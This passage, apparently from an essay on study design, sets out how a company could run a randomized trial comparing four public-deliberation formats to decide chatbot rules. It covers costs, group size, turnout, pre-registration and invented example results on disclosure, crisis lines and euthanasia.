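A pilot can't provide a reliable estimate of ρ either. With eight groups of 12, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.06, so the company could not tell 0.02 from 0.10. Hemming, Taljaard and colleagues warn against using pilots to estimate effects or intraclass correlations in *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* (2023), and report that a typical pilot of this kind has only about eight clusters. Pilots are still useful for testing procedures. AHRQ, for example, tried each of its formats on fewer than ten people to check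 recruitment, materials and technology.

### What the arms cost

The *Brief Citizens' Deliberation Facilitator's Guide*, written for the health trial, assigns one facilitator and one note taker to a two-hour group of 12. Reading took an hour in that trial, and Li and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour. The other figures behind the table are assumptions: 15 minutes for each survey, half an hour of voting, and the same staff for a fishbowl as for a small group. Anthropic's 2023 vote drew about 1.1 statements per participant, so 480 voters might write 540. The table includes one minute of moderator time per statement.

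| Arm, with 480 people | Hours per participant | Staff hours | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.5 | 0 | $14,400 |
| Small mixed groups | 3.5 | 160 | $33,600 |
| Fishbowl | 3.5 | 160 | $33,600 |
| Asynchronous voting | 2 | 9 | $19,200 |

The total is about 330 staff hours and $101,000, before recruitment, training and analysis. An automated moderator could replace most of the facilitators, but it would also change the format.

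A citizens' panel would take four staff hours per participant, compared with 20 minutes in the two-hour groups. The trial's *Citizens' Panel Facilitator's Guide* assigns three facilitators and one note taker to 24 people for three eight-hour days. Panels for 480 people would take 1,920 staff hours, so the design leaves them out.

Costs also affect the best group size. Candel and van Breukelen give a formula for the size that provides the most precision for the money:

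best group size = √[(cost per group ÷ cost per participant) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

If staff earn $50 an hour, a group costs $200 to run and each member costs another $70. The most cost-effective size is about 12 if ρ is 0.02, but only 5 if ρ is 0.10. A group of 5 has fewer points of view, so the company should not choose the size on cost alone.

### What to fix in advance

The company should publish its analysis plan before anyone takes part, so that it can't choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. The main outcomes should be each person's final private ratings of the three rules. People should also write down the reason that mattered most to them, and readers who don't know which arm each answer came from should sort the reasons into categories.

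Transcripts give a weaker comparison of the arms because each group produces only one. With 40 groups per arm, comparing whole discussions has 80% power only for differences of about 0.63 between-group standard deviations or more.

The timetable should also be set in advance. In the health trial's two-hour session, welcomes and background took 35 minutes and the closing recap took 10, which left 75 minutes for discussion. Divided among three rules and 12 people, that is about two minutes per person for each rule. Groups should discuss the rules in random order, since the last one may get less attention. On the Stanford platform, groups can vote to move on when they have said enough, but a company testing formats should set equal times instead, or some groups will discuss a rule for much longer than others.

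The minimum speaking share could be 2%, or 30 seconds of each 25-minute discussion, for anyone who wants to speak. The facilitator would invite people below the minimum to speak. In the fishbowl, the minimum could apply to each side instead, at a third of the time. Groups that miss the minimum should stay in the main analysis, because dropping them would undo the random assignment.

All four arms should also end with a private ballot and no joint decision. Otherwise the company might mistake the effect of a unanimity rule for an effect of discussion. In the health trial's script, participants ticked the statement closest to their view, and the facilitator then asked for a show of hands. The company should leave out the show of hands because it could also influence the results.

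Turnout is the hardest thing to equalize across formats. In the health trial, 91% of people assigned to reading took part, compared with 68% to 75% in the discussion formats. Turnout was also higher among college graduates (79%) than among people with no education beyond high school (68%). Even with a fair lottery, the people who join a live discussion may differ from those who complete a survey.

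The safest analysis compares people by the group they were assigned to, even if they never attended, and AHRQ planned to survey absentees for this purpose. But if a third of people don't attend and don't change their minds, a difference of 0.2 among attendees shrinks to 0.13 overall.

Assigning people to arms late avoids much of this loss. Participants could all check in online at the same hour and learn their arm only then. Li and colleagues assigned people after they had entered the study, and about a fifth of the recruits dropped out, but at similar rates in all three conditions. The company could also accept only people willing to join any arm, since no arm takes more than three and a half hours. AHRQ could not do this because one of its formats was a 20-hour panel.

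The company must also recruit enough people to cover losses. AHRQ expected to lose 30% and planned to recruit 1,680 people to end up with 1,296, but a 30% loss would leave only 1,176. To end up with 1,920 people at that rate, the company needs to recruit about 2,740 (1,920 ÷ 0.7).

Some people will still skip the final survey. If 80% of an arm answers and 60% of those support a rule, support in the whole arm could be from 48% to 68%. The company should publish that range for each arm.

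### From results to rules

Suppose the company decides in advance that a rule has support in an arm if at least 60% of people rate it above the midpoint. For 480 people in groups of 12, the margin of error is about five points, so 60% is a safe majority. The invented results are as follows:

| Share in support (invented) | Survey | Small groups | Fishbowl | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say it is an AI when a user sincerely asks | 88% | 91% | 90% | 86% |
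| Offer a crisis line only if the user seems to be in danger | 41% | 63% | 47% | 43% |
| Give its own view on euthanasia when asked | 62% | 46% | 47% | 49% |

The first rule has strong support in every arm, so the company can make it a firm rule, which users can't override. The agreement might still come from the shared briefing. To check, the company could give a briefing written by its critics to a random half of the groups in each arm and to half of the people who only take the survey.

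The second rule has support only in the small groups. The company also has to compare the arms directly, because 61% in one arm and 59% in another would not show that format mattered. Here the smallest gap is 16 points, more than four times its standard error. If the written reasons show that 30% of people in the small groups, but fewer than 10% elsewhere, wanted the chatbot to treat people who ask about dying as capable adults, the company should record that value with the format that produced it and test it again with new participants.

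Mushkani's Montréal project already keeps such a record, a "value register" of the disagreements that remain after discussion. These disagreements limit how people may use the resulting models.

The new test should check a possible explanation for the first gap, such as that patients in the small groups persuaded the others. To test this, the company could place someone with experience of serious illness in a random half of the new groups. If support rises only in those groups, people changed their answers because of what they heard, and the company can add patients' accounts to the briefing for everyone. The company should recruit enough people to detect a smaller gap than the first one, since a result that stands out among many is probably exaggerated.

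The third rule has majority support only in the survey. The company could test it again too, or let users choose in their settings whether the chatbot gives its opinion. A setting makes sense when the choice mainly affects the person who makes it. A setting would work poorly for the crisis line, because someone who had switched the crisis line off might later be in danger. The company still has to choose a default for the chatbot's opinions, and should say that the public did not settle that default.

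A rule that participants support in two or three arms could become a default that users can change, with a published note listing the formats in which it had support.

### Whether agreement favors bland rules

One objection to this design is that a rule can win support in every format by being vague. "Handle euthanasia sensitively" would probably pass in all four arms without settling anything. Ratings also make it hard to see whether discussion changes support for rules that are already popular. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, which reports Deliberative Polls in six middle-income countries, notes that participants rated many of the 45 proposals so highly before discussion that the ratings had little room to rise.

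Agreement is more informative when people have to give something up. The company could use a fixed budget, as Anthis and colleagues did, and ask participants to divide 100 points between conflicting considerations, such as giving a straight answer and avoiding influence over a vulnerable person.

The study could also check whether a rule is specific enough to use. For each of ten test conversations, two people would separately choose the reply that follows the rule. If they often chose different replies, the rule would be too vague to be firm, however popular it was.

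These checks screen out empty rules, but they can't make people agree on the difficult ones. If the company kept only rules that passed in every arm, its specification might cover disclosure and leave out euthanasia. Users would still ask the chatbot about euthanasia, and the company's staff and training data would determine its answers. The company should therefore write a provisional rule for each contested question and publish the results from all four arms beside it.
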